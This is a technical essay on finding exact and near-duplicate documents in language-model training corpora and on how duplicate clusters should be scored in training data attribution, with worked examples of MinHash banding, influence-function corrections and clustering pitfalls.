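A search for near-duplicates has to avoid comparing every pair of documents, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents. C4 has about 360 million documents, which form about 65 quadrillion pairs.

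### Exact copies and shared passages

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and identical texts always get the same number. One can find exact copies in a single pass through the data by computing every document's number and looking for repeats. According to Lee and colleagues, C4's creators did this for every paragraph, while RealNews's creators hashed only the first 100 characters of each article. The RealNews rule misses the match when an agency story begins with a town's name on one site and "(AP)" on another, and it treats two different stories as copies if their first 100 characters are the same.

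Hashing whole documents also misses a copy inside a longer page, such as an article pasted into a forum thread, but a suffix array can find it. The method joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts its suffixes alphabetically, where a suffix is the text from any position to the end. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in the word. In a corpus, suffixes that begin with the same passage also end up close together, so a single scan of the sorted list finds every repeated passage.

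Lee and colleagues looked for passages of at least 50 tokens. The computation grows only linearly with the length of the data, and the array takes eight bytes per token. But the minimum length excludes short documents. In LM1B, a collection of single sentences from news commentary, 90 percent of the examples have fewer than 50 tokens, so they can never match.

A suffix array also gives the position of each shared passage, so a researcher studying why a model recites an article can delete a copy pasted into a forum thread and keep the rest of the thread.

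### Near-duplicates

Scattered edits can break up every long shared passage, so near-duplicates need a measure of overall similarity. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of five-token runs in two documents. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of runs that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

MinHash estimates $s$ without comparing the documents directly. A hash function assigns each run an effectively random number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number from each document. Every distinct run in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two kept numbers match if both documents contain that run, which happens with probability $s$. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of numbers, called its signature.

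Comparing all the signatures would again mean comparing every pair. Banding avoids this by cutting each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band, which a computer can check by hashing the bands. All $r$ numbers in a band agree with probability $s^r$, so the probability of at least one matching band is

$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b.$$

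Lee and colleagues used signatures of 9,000 numbers, split into 450 bands of 20 (their paper swaps $r$ and $b$). At a similarity of 0.8, a given band matches with probability $0.8^{20}$, or 0.0115, and at least one of the 450 bands matches with probability 99.5 percent. The probability of at least one match falls to 30 percent at a similarity of 0.7 and to 1.6 percent at 0.6.

Jaccard similarity falls quickly when edits are scattered, because one changed token alters up to five runs. The table shows the effect on a 100-token text when the changed tokens are far enough apart that no run contains two of them. I calculated the probabilities from the formula.

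| Tokens changed | Jaccard similarity | Found with 450 bands of 20 | Found with 900 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.32 | almost 0% | 0.9% |

With bands of 20, the search would usually miss a text with four of its 100 tokens changed. It would almost never find one with ten changes, although Shilov and colleagues found that such a variant was worth about 0.6 of an exact copy in training. Shorter bands find more of these texts but also produce more false matches. For two texts with a similarity of 0.5, they raise the probability of becoming a candidate pair from 0.04 percent to 58 percent.

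Edits in one place lower the similarity less than scattered edits do. Replacing five neighbouring tokens in an 800-token article leaves a Jaccard similarity of about 0.98, so the search would almost certainly find an agency story with a new dateline.

Lee and colleagues then checked each candidate pair by its edit similarity,

$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}},$$

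where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. They kept pairs above 0.8. This check removes false matches, but it cannot recover a pair that the first search missed. The text with ten changed tokens has an edit similarity of 0.9 and would have passed.

### Paraphrases and grouping

A good paraphrase may share few five-token runs with the original, so the search has to compare meanings. One way is to embed each document, find its nearest neighbours and keep the pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Kazdan and colleagues' work suggests that pages made from one template can also have very similar embeddings, so these pairs need a second check. A reader or a language model could judge whether the two texts give the same information. Another option is to compare the texts' gradients, which is more directly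 relevant to attribution, but the result depends on the model and the stage of training.

Lee and colleagues formed clusters by drawing a graph with one point per document and a line between every two documents that matched. Each connected component, meaning a set of documents linked directly or through other documents, became a cluster. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C do not match. In C4 this produced about 1.8 million clusters of two documents and 280 clusters of more than 5,000.

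### The leave-cluster-out score

For a cluster $C$ and a target $z$, the leave-cluster-out score is

$$\mathrm{LCO}(C \to z) = L(z;\, A(D \setminus C)) - L(z;\, A(D)).$$

The leave-cluster-out score is the leave-one-out formula applied to a set instead of a single example, so the two scores are equal when the cluster has only one member. In the coverage model that Bai and Zhi analyse, the leave-cluster-out score is the cluster's full benefit $u$.

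The simplest way to measure a cluster's influence is to retrain without the cluster, using several random seeds. This is feasible for one newspaper article but not for every cluster in a corpus. Testing 50 clusters the way *LoRIF* tested 50 single texts would take 2,550 training runs.

Random subsets reduce the cost, as they did for single examples. For each model, the researcher makes one random draw per cluster and includes either all of its members or none. The estimate is

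$$\mathbb{E}_{S \supseteq C}\,[M(A(S), z)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \cap C = \varnothing}\,[M(A(S), z)],$$

the average performance of models trained on the whole cluster minus that of models trained on none of it.

In the coverage model this difference is exactly $u$, regardless of the number of copies or the probability $p$ of including a cluster. Researchers therefore don't need the low $p$ that sampling documents separately requires for large clusters. They can include 90 percent of the data in each subset, which keeps the models trained on those subsets close to the one they want to explain.

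High values of $p$ leave fewer models without the cluster. Suppose performance has standard deviation $\sigma$ across models, including variation due to the other clusters. With 400 models and $p = 0.5$, the standard error of the estimate is $0.10\sigma$. At $p = 0.9$, only about 40 models exclude a given cluster, and the standard error rises to $0.17\sigma$.

Zhang and colleagues and Meeus and colleagues could have sampled whole clusters in their studies of self-influence with the same number of training runs.

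### A control for missing text

Removing a cluster also makes the training set smaller. The model may train for fewer steps, or repeat the remaining documents more often to fill the same number of steps, and either change can affect the loss on $z$ even if the cluster has nothing to do with it. A control model therefore needs to lose the same number of tokens of unrelated text. If $R$ is a random set of unrelated documents with as many tokens as $C$, the corrected score is

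$$L(z;\, A(D \setminus C)) - L(z;\, A(D \setminus R)),$$

averaged over several choices of $R$ and several seeds.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an idea of how large these side effects can be in image generation. It tests attribution methods by removing the highest-scoring training images, usually 2 percent of the data, and generating the target image again. Removing random images instead lowered the similarity between the target and the new image by about 2 to 3 percent. Without that control, an attribution method would get credit for a change that any removal causes.

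Forty unrelated documents usually contain more distinct information than forty copies of one article. This hardly matters if the target is recitation of that article. For general language ability, however, deleting the unrelated documents as a control may hurt the model more than deleting the cluster, which could make the cluster appear harmful. One solution is to replace the cluster with fresh text of the same length to keep the training set the same size. Another is to use a different duplicate cluster of similar size for the control deletion.

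### Adding up influence estimates

Retraining hundreds of models is too expensive for most commercial language models, so researchers look for estimates that need only one trained model. They usually compute an influence estimate for each member of the group and add up the estimates. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this method in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits, and built 1,700 groups per dataset. Some groups contained points with similar features or gradients, and others contained random points or points with high influence. They retrained the model without each group and compared the actual effect with the sum of the estimates.

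The sums usually underestimated the effects, often by a lot, but ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.99. This would be good enough to find the clusters that matter most.

Part of the agreement may come from group size. The groups contained between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data, and removing a larger group tends to change both measures more. Most of the groups also left similar points in the training data when removed, whereas removing a whole duplicate cluster is meant to leave none.

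In the ridge example, summing influence estimates can put a cluster and a unique text in the wrong order. Suppose the model trains on one cluster of ten copies and one unique text whose features are perpendicular to theirs. The summed influence estimate is 0.083 for the cluster and 0.25 for the unique text. But removing the cluster lowers the prediction for its text by 0.909, while removing the unique text lowers the prediction for that text by 0.5.

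Koh and colleagues derive a correction for this case. Suppose that $k$ identical copies leave a linear two-class model. If the curvature of the loss at the copies is $c$, their feature vector is $x$ and $H$ is the Hessian with all the data present, then a better estimate is

$$\frac{\text{summed influence}}{1 - k\,c\,x^{\top} H^{-1} x}.$$

This is the one-step Newton approximation, which recalculates the Hessian without the removed points. In the ridge example, $c$ and $x$ are 1, $H$ is 11 and $k$ is 10. The denominator is $1/11$, so the correction multiplies 0.083 by 11 and gives the exact answer, 0.909. The denominator rises from near 0 toward 1 as more of the other data resembles the removed copies, so two clusters with the same summed influence can have very different effects. Koh and colleagues found a low correlation between the summed influences and the Newton estimates on artificial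 data made of repeated points.

For general groups, the Newton approximation requires a new inverse Hessian for each group. It was accurate on most of the datasets tested, but it takes too much computation for a large language model with millions of clusters.

### Correcting for interactions

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the simple estimate of how the parameters move and improve the estimate of how the target responds. Write $u_x = H^{-1}\nabla L(x)$ for the parameter shift due to one example, up to a factor of $1/n$, and $u_C$ for the sum of these shifts over a cluster. With $H_z$ as the matrix of second derivatives of the target's loss, their estimate is

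$$\mathrm{LCO}(C \to z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z)^{\top} u_C + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_C^{\top} H_z\, u_C.$$

The first term is the summed influence. The second adds a contribution for every pair of examples, which is positive if the two examples shift the model in similar directions with respect to the target. For $m$ exact copies, the first term is proportional to $m$ and the second to $m^2$.

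Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a small image network on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they formed 50 groups, usually of 400 examples, by choosing a random training example and adding those for which the model gave the most similar outputs. They then retrained the model without each group. The correction improved the rank correlation with the actual effects in every case, by up to 0.67. The summed estimates correlated strongly with the actual effects on the digits but hardly at all in the harder cases. They did much worse than in the 2019 study, perhaps because all the groups in each test were the same size and most of the models were neural networks.

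These groups were not duplicate clusters. Two very different pictures of a seven can produce nearly the same output, and many similar examples remained after each removal. For exact copies, the correction can be far too small. In the ridge example with ten copies and half the squared error as the target's loss, the summed influence is 0.0075, the corrected estimate is 0.0109, and the true increase in loss is 0.496. Most of the error arises because the correction uses the same estimated parameter shift as before, 0.083, when the true shift is 0.909.

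Heo and colleagues' own formula for two-class logistic regression suggests that the problem is worst for well-learned text. The formula multiplies the prediction errors of the two examples. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent for both copies, each error is 0.01 and their product is 0.0001, so the interaction almost disappears.

An older method, from *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019), instead corrects the parameter shift by adding a second-order term. In logistic regression on artificial data, this made estimates for randomly chosen groups track retraining more closely. In the ridge example, a second-order expansion raises the estimated shift from 0.083 to 0.158, still far from 0.909. Heo and colleagues also tried adding the older correction to theirs, but it either made little difference or made the results much worse.

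Their method was more useful for selecting data. They chose 5 percent of a pool of 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. After each choice, the interaction term lowered the priority of similar candidates. The fine-tuned model averaged 66.9 on seven tasks, compared with 57.3 for summed influence and 63.0 for random selection. The extra step took about 50 seconds per task. These scores are good evidence that ignoring redundancy harms selection, but the researchers did not count the duplicates in the pool or measure leave-cluster-out scores.

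*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores a set jointly in another way, by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes when the whole set is removed. It replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty has an explicit formula. In the simplest case, with a prior variance and a noise variance of 1, ten copies reduce the variance of a prediction from 1 to $1/11$. Removing one copy raises the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by 0.05, while removing all ten raises it by 1.20. The ten individual scores add up to only 0.48. Scoring the set jointly avoids this underestimate, provided that the Gaussian process is a good substitute for the network.

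### Learned group scores

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the effects of groups. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with AirRep, the method in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. They fine-tuned a small language model on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples and recorded its losses on other texts. They then trained an encoder, which turns each text into an embedding, to predict which subset would help a given target more.

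AirRep does not add up the members' scores. Let $a_i$ be the inner product of the target's embedding and that of example $x_i$. The score of a set $S$ is the weighted average

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\, a_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{|a_i|}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{|a_j|}}.$$

Examples closely related to the target get more weight. If $S$ consists of ten exact copies, each has a weight of one tenth, and the set scores the same as a single copy. An unweighted sum would be ten times as large. This result resembles the coverage model, but if the set also contains other texts, each further copy can still raise the score.

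Sun and colleagues compared the method's predictions with the actual losses of models trained on 100 new random subsets. The average rank correlation across four datasets was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best influence-function method. Replacing the weighted average with a plain one lowered the correlation to 0.20. The general-purpose embedding model used as the encoder's starting point reached only 0.08. Grouping paraphrases by general-purpose embeddings may therefore be unreliable, since texts with similar embeddings may not have similar effects in training.

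A random subset of 1,000 examples seldom contains a whole duplicate cluster, so the gain from weighting is weak evidence about duplicates. AirRep also predicts the result of training on a set, so estimating a leave-cluster-out score would require subtracting the predicted score of the corpus without the cluster from that of the full corpus. The full corpus is much larger than any set in the experiment.

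### Three ways to score a cluster

A researcher who has found the clusters can use them in three ways. The first is to deduplicate the data, train a new model and attribute its behaviour to the remaining documents. The second is to score every document in the original data and add up the scores within each cluster. The third is to remove whole clusters. In the results below, $f(m)$ is performance with $m$ copies when nothing else changes. The examples use the illustrative curves from earlier sections, and the second column adds up leave-one-out scores.

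| | Deduplicate, then attribute | Attribute, then add up | Remove the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $f(1)-f(0)$ | $m\,[f(m)-f(m-1)]$ | $f(m)-f(0)$ |
| Coverage model, 10 copies | $u$ | 0 | $u$ |
| Ridge example, 10 copies | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| S-shaped curve, 10 copies | 0.100 | 0.174 | 0.917 |
| Exact recitation of 50 tokens, 25 copies | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Deduplicating first works when one copy is enough to produce the behavior being attributed, and it suits a developer who plans to train on deduplicated data anyway. But the resulting scores apply to the new model rather than the original. If the original model reproduces an article because its training data contained forty copies, the new model may not reproduce it at all, which leaves nothing to attribute. The choice of which copy to keep also determines which website gets the score.

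Adding up scores afterwards lets one change the clusters without scoring the documents again, but the total may be wrong, depending on the type of score. Shapley values add up to the cluster's full benefit in the coverage model, while leave-one-out scores can add up to too little or, as in the last row, too much. The total can also be too low or too high for self-influence from random subsets. If each subset contains a quarter of the documents, the coverage model gives a total of $1.5u$ for a pair, $0.75u$ for ten copies and $0.0005u$ for forty.

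Removing a whole cluster directly measures the effect of the repeated text on the original model. This requires retraining the model or estimating the cluster's effect, and the result doesn't determine how to divide credit within the cluster. For legal or commercial purposes, one could measure the cluster's effect and then divide the credit using a separate rule, such as equal shares or priority for the original publisher.

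### Tests of group and individual scores

Experiments on groups usually don't test groups of duplicates. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) argues for scoring groups because scoring every document takes a lot of computation, and because removing one example among billions is unlikely to change a model by a statistically significant amount. Both reasons apply to unique documents as much as to copies. *HyperINF* (2024) retrains language models without groups of examples, but it forms its five groups by ranking all the training data by estimated influence, so copies of a text may share a group with unrelated examples.

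Fact-tracing benchmarks come closer, because several documents can support one fact. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of differently worded documents per invented fact, attribution methods found a smaller share of them. On an existing benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, they also deleted the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. At the largest number of deletions, its factual accuracy fell by 8 percent with standard TRAK and by 40 percent after they changed the loss used for TRAK's gradients. With EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30 to 46 percent when they made the same change and also scored each document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens. Deleting many documents together is a better test than measuring the share of documents found, since a model can still learn a fact if even a few of its sources remain. But every method in the study ranks single documents, so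 the study does not compare them with methods that score clusters.

None of these studies scores the same clusters both as separate documents and as whole units, so none isolates the effect of duplication. This comparison would take fairly little compute with the invented facts, because a model trained on none of the documents that state a fact can only guess the answer. The effect of removing them all is therefore roughly the accuracy of the model trained on them minus the accuracy of guessing. That effect should stay about the same whether one document states the fact or fifty, as long as the model learns it. Researchers could check which group estimates also stay the same and which shrink or grow with the number of documents.

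Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that researchers should score the unit that the developer can change. Their main example, from work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language, supports scoring units smaller than documents. Dropping the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10 percent. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33 percent and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalizing about 2 percent of the tokens during training, chosen by token-level influence scores, reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten with little loss of fluency.

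## Cases in which a duplicate cluster is the wrong unit

Grouping works well for forty reprints of one article because each reprint closely resembles all the others. But many documents resemble one another only partly or share just one passage. Grouping these can produce a misleading leave-cluster-out score, even if every individual match is correct.

### Chains of similar documents

Suppose documents A and B have a similarity of 0.75, B and C also have a similarity of 0.75, and A and C have a similarity of only 0.50. At a threshold of 0.7, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. Grouping by connected components puts all three in one cluster. If every pair in a cluster has to match, B can join A or C but not both, and the rule does not determine which. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) describes a method that keeps every pair in a cluster above a minimum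 similarity, but its clusters depend on the order in which the algorithm receives the documents.

The grouping rule can change the score a lot. For example, if the three similarities are cosines between feature vectors of length 1, all three texts have the label 1, and we use the minimum-norm fitting from the earlier two-vector example, then a model trained on all three texts predicts 1 for each. The table shows how far the predictions fall after different removals.

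| Texts removed | Fall for A | Fall for B | Fall for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B has no exact copy, but its leave-one-out score is exactly zero because A and C together predict it perfectly. A's score is 0.29 if it forms a cluster by itself, 0.50 if its cluster includes B, and 1.00 if clustering by connected components also adds C.

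Longer chains of near-duplicates can join documents with nothing in common. For Jaccard similarity $s$, the distance $1-s$ obeys the triangle inequality, so two links of 0.75 guarantee a similarity of at least 0.50 between the ends, but with four such links the similarity can be zero. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) illustrates this with a series of images in which a cat gradually turns into a dog. *CleanPatrick* (2025) questions whether the first and last frames of a series are near-duplicates when only consecutive frames clearly are.

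*VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) measured the effect on a benchmark of 50,000 captioned images. One classifier made no false match among the labelled test pairs, but its clusters joined 7,711,852 pairs of records that showed different things. The largest cluster the paper describes had 33,362 records. One of its links came from a photograph of people playing frisbee whose caption wrongly described a giraffe and a zebra. The record matched other frisbee records by its image and giraffe records by its caption.

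Most of the falsely joined pairs had several paths between them, so deleting a single link could not separate them. Limiting the size of each cluster reduced the false joins to 385. A limit makes sense when real clusters are small, but it could split a widely republished text. With a limit of ten, the forty pages carrying the taxi article would form at least four clusters, and removing any one cluster would leave at least thirty copies.

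Raising the threshold doesn't always help either. In an example from *Unsupervised record matching with noisy and incomplete data* (2017), the similarity measure puts "Joey Bruin" closer to "Joan Lurin" than to "Joey B", so any threshold low enough to match "Joey Bruin" with "Joey B" also matches "Joey Bruin" with "Joan Lurin", a different person.

Attribution usually starts from a particular text, so there is often no need to divide the whole corpus into clusters. A researcher can remove that text and everything that matches it directly. If A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C, the researcher would remove A and B to study A, and all three to study B. A chain of matches cannot enlarge these groups, but the groups overlap, so their scores cannot be added up.

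### Pages that differ in one fact

Most rules for grouping near-duplicates put the Wikipedia articles on places in Virginia in one cluster. The leave-cluster-out score measures how much the model depends on these articles for their shared template. But the county of a particular place may appear on only one page, which would then be the right unit for attributing that fact.

Suppose one article in a near-duplicate cluster has 50 tokens, two of which name a county, and the model predicts those two correctly only if it has trained on that article. Removing the article lowers average accuracy over its tokens by 0.04, even though the model no longer predicts the county correctly. The researcher should therefore remove only that article and measure the change on the two county tokens.

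*Integrated Influence* (2025) criticizes leave-one-out methods because removing an example takes out only its unique information, while the information it shares with other examples stays in the training data. The objection is fair if the question is how the model learned the template, but if the question is about the county, leaving the shared wording in place is an advantage.

The cluster score doesn't separate the two questions, because removing the cluster removes the county along with the other pages. The other pages in the cluster may help the model learn the fact by teaching it where in the sentence a county name belongs, or they may interfere by training it to expect other counties. Another training run that keeps this page and removes the rest of the cluster would show how well the model learns the county without them.

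An attribution method can also miss the tokens that matter. In one task, Yu and colleagues taught a model invented rules for sending objects to named queues. For one query, a document that stated the right rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. When they removed the factor that shrinks the gradients of confidently predicted tokens, the document rose to 12th. Across documents, the highest-scoring tokens had often been the names of items, but after the change they were more often the words that matched the answer.

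Members of a correct cluster can differ in important facts even without a template. In 50 clusters sampled from the image benchmark, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that keeping one record per cluster and deleting the rest lost a fact in 70 to 141 of 187 deletions (37% to 75%). The range reflects strict and lenient counts by two AI auditors, so the exact rate is uncertain.

### Documents that quote several sources

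A press roundup may quote three newspaper investigations, each with its own cluster of reprints. Assigning the roundup to one of these clusters leaves out the other two quotations. Such pages may be fairly common. Zhang and colleagues found low self-influence for hotair.com, a commentary site that often quotes news articles, and suspected that the duplicated text was one reason.

Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, grouped historical American newspaper articles by original source. They removed news summaries because these had no clear cluster, and they did not count two articles as duplicates merely because both contained the same quotation. These choices are sensible for finding reprints, but a summary still matters in an attribution study if the model trained on it.

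Suppose a 1,000-token roundup of three investigations quotes 100 tokens from one of them, an 800-token article. The two documents share about 96 of 1,700 five-token runs, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.06, so a search for similar documents would miss the match. If the roundup were added to the article's cluster by hand, removing the cluster would also remove the roundup's commentary and its quotations from the other two investigations.

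Using passages as the unit avoids both problems. The researcher deletes only the quoted passage, as with the article pasted into a forum thread, so the roundup contributes one passage to each of three clusters. Passages are better for finding out why a model recites the quotation, but whole documents are better for measuring what the commentary site contributed.

A passage is tied to the text around it. If it is deleted, the next sentence may refer to words that are no longer there. One control is to delete an unrelated passage of the same length from the same documents. Scoring individual tokens doesn't solve the problem, because the model's internal state at each token also depends on the preceding text. For this reason, Yu and colleagues treat a token's score as a local gradient signal, not as the effect of deleting the token.

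Another option is to keep documents whole and let clusters overlap. *Hierarchical Single-Linkage Clustering for Community Detection with Overlaps and Outliers* (2025) extends grouping by chains of links to allow overlap, and considers similarities between links as well as between items. If an algorithm groups the links, a roundup can belong to every cluster that contains one of its links. This describes the roundup more accurately, but removing any of the three clusters still deletes the whole document, and adding the three scores would count its contribution three times.

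### One fact in unrelated articles

When Butterball recalled ground turkey because of possible salmonella, news sites published different reports. Zhang and colleagues found that one report in the training data had an influence of 0.036 on another site's report, compared with a self-influence of 0.209. Each report was therefore a poor substitute for the other's wording, but a model could learn about the recall from either one.

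Suppose two reports of the same recall each have their own cluster of reprints. Removing one cluster leaves the other, so the model can still answer a question about the recall, and the leave-cluster-out score is again near zero. Either cluster can replace the other, just as copies within a cluster can.

Removing every document that states the fact may not be enough, because the model might infer the recall from a document that doesn't state it directly, such as a later article about the company's losses. Removing those documents too makes the group wider. Kazdan and colleagues describe documents as generated by a hierarchy that runs from broad topics through more specific meanings to wording. Two documents can agree at one level and differ at the next, so the hierarchy provides no natural point at which to stop widening the group.

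For a specific fact, a researcher can tell when enough documents have been removed by asking the model a question with a checkable answer. The researcher first removes the documents that state the fact and retrains. If the model can still answer, the researcher removes more documents until it can't, then puts back any that didn't need to be removed. The documents that stay out form a minimal set like the one in the earlier discussion of Wright's test. This set is a usable unit of attribution but no longer a duplicate cluster, because its members may have nothing in common except that fact.

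This procedure is less useful for general knowledge. To make a model forget that raw poultry can carry salmonella, one might have to remove most of the food safety text in the corpus. The model would then do worse on many other questions. Asking it some of those questions would show whether the removed documents were the sources of one fact or a whole topic.

The amount of text to remove can also jump when a looser definition of a duplicate takes in unrelated text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a filter that deleted passages sharing a run of 20 tokens with any of the target sequences removed about 0.6 percent of the training tokens. A 10-token filter removed 1.6 percent, and the 5-token filter described earlier removed 31 percent. A filter for only one sequence would remove far less.

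Groups that are too broad also hide differences that a model has to learn. Bai and Zhi selected images from CIFAR-100 using only its broad categories. A model trained on the most typical images in each category reached 24 percent accuracy on the finer classes, compared with 42 percent when the images were chosen to cover the variety within each category.

### Questions about one document

Heo and colleagues point out that most applications of attribution concern groups of examples. A request to erase one document is an exception. The leave-one-out score measures what deleting that document would change. The cluster score describes a larger deletion that includes other people's documents, which the owner of the first may have no right to remove.

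The owner may care less about the deletion than about its effect, such as stopping the model from reciting the page. In that case the cluster score is useful because it shows what removing all the copies would achieve. Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, and retraining without that data is the accepted standard for success. Yet *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* found that models retrained this way could still complete some of the removed text. If removing the whole cluster also has little effect, blocking the output may be the only practical remedy.

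Neither score shows that the page was in the training data. Confirming that requires checking the data itself. If the request concerns personal information, the relevant group may be every page that mentions the person, even if the pages share no wording.

| Question | What to remove | What the score does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Would deleting this page change the model? | The page | Whether the model learned the text from copies |
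| Did the training data teach the model to recite this article? | Every copy, including long quotations | How to divide credit among the copies |
| Did this templated page teach the model its one distinctive fact? | The page, measuring only the words that state the fact | How much the other pages helped |
| Did the training data teach the model this fact? | Every document that states it | Which document or publisher mattered most |

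### Reporting both scores and testing the threshold

The same page can appear in all four rows of the table, so a researcher has to choose the question before choosing the unit. Reporting the individual and cluster scores together, with a list of the documents removed, is still useful. A low individual score with a high cluster score indicates redundancy within the cluster. If both are low, the model may never have learned the text, or the search may have missed other sources.

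A text's individual score can also be higher than its cluster's score. In the earlier example of a news report with a corrected figure, two texts had a cosine of 0.95 but the labels 1 and 0. Removing the second text changed the prediction for that text from 0 to 0.95. Removing both texts leaves a model that has learned nothing and predicts 0, as the original model did, so the cluster score is zero. Silcock and colleagues labelled articles updated with breaking news as different from the earlier versions, and this example suggests that attribution studies should often do the same.

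Researchers should also recalculate the cluster score at several similarity thresholds. In the chain example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 raises A's score from 0.29 to 1.00. Such a jump could come from adding real copies or from creating a chain, so researchers need to read the documents that joined the cluster.

A high similarity threshold can miss copies, so it is not always the cautious choice. In Silcock and colleagues' collection, articles from the same original source had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23 on five-word sequences, and 19 percent of matching pairs shared no ten-word sequence. Scanning errors and heavy cutting by local editors caused much of this difference, so copies on the modern web are probably easier to match. A trained embedding model reproduced the human grouping better than word overlap did, scoring 91.5 against 75.0 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement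 and 100 is perfect agreement.

Even a score that stays the same across thresholds can miss sources. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes fine-tuning models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of a single text. When about half the tokens in each version were replaced at random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word. An edit-similarity threshold of 0.8 would have excluded all of these versions from the original's cluster. The researchers designed them to evade matching, so ordinary web text is unlikely to contain so many. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn a text from sources that no usual threshold would group with it.

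Testing several thresholds does not always require separate retraining for each one. If a cluster has the same members at two thresholds, the same training runs can be used for both.
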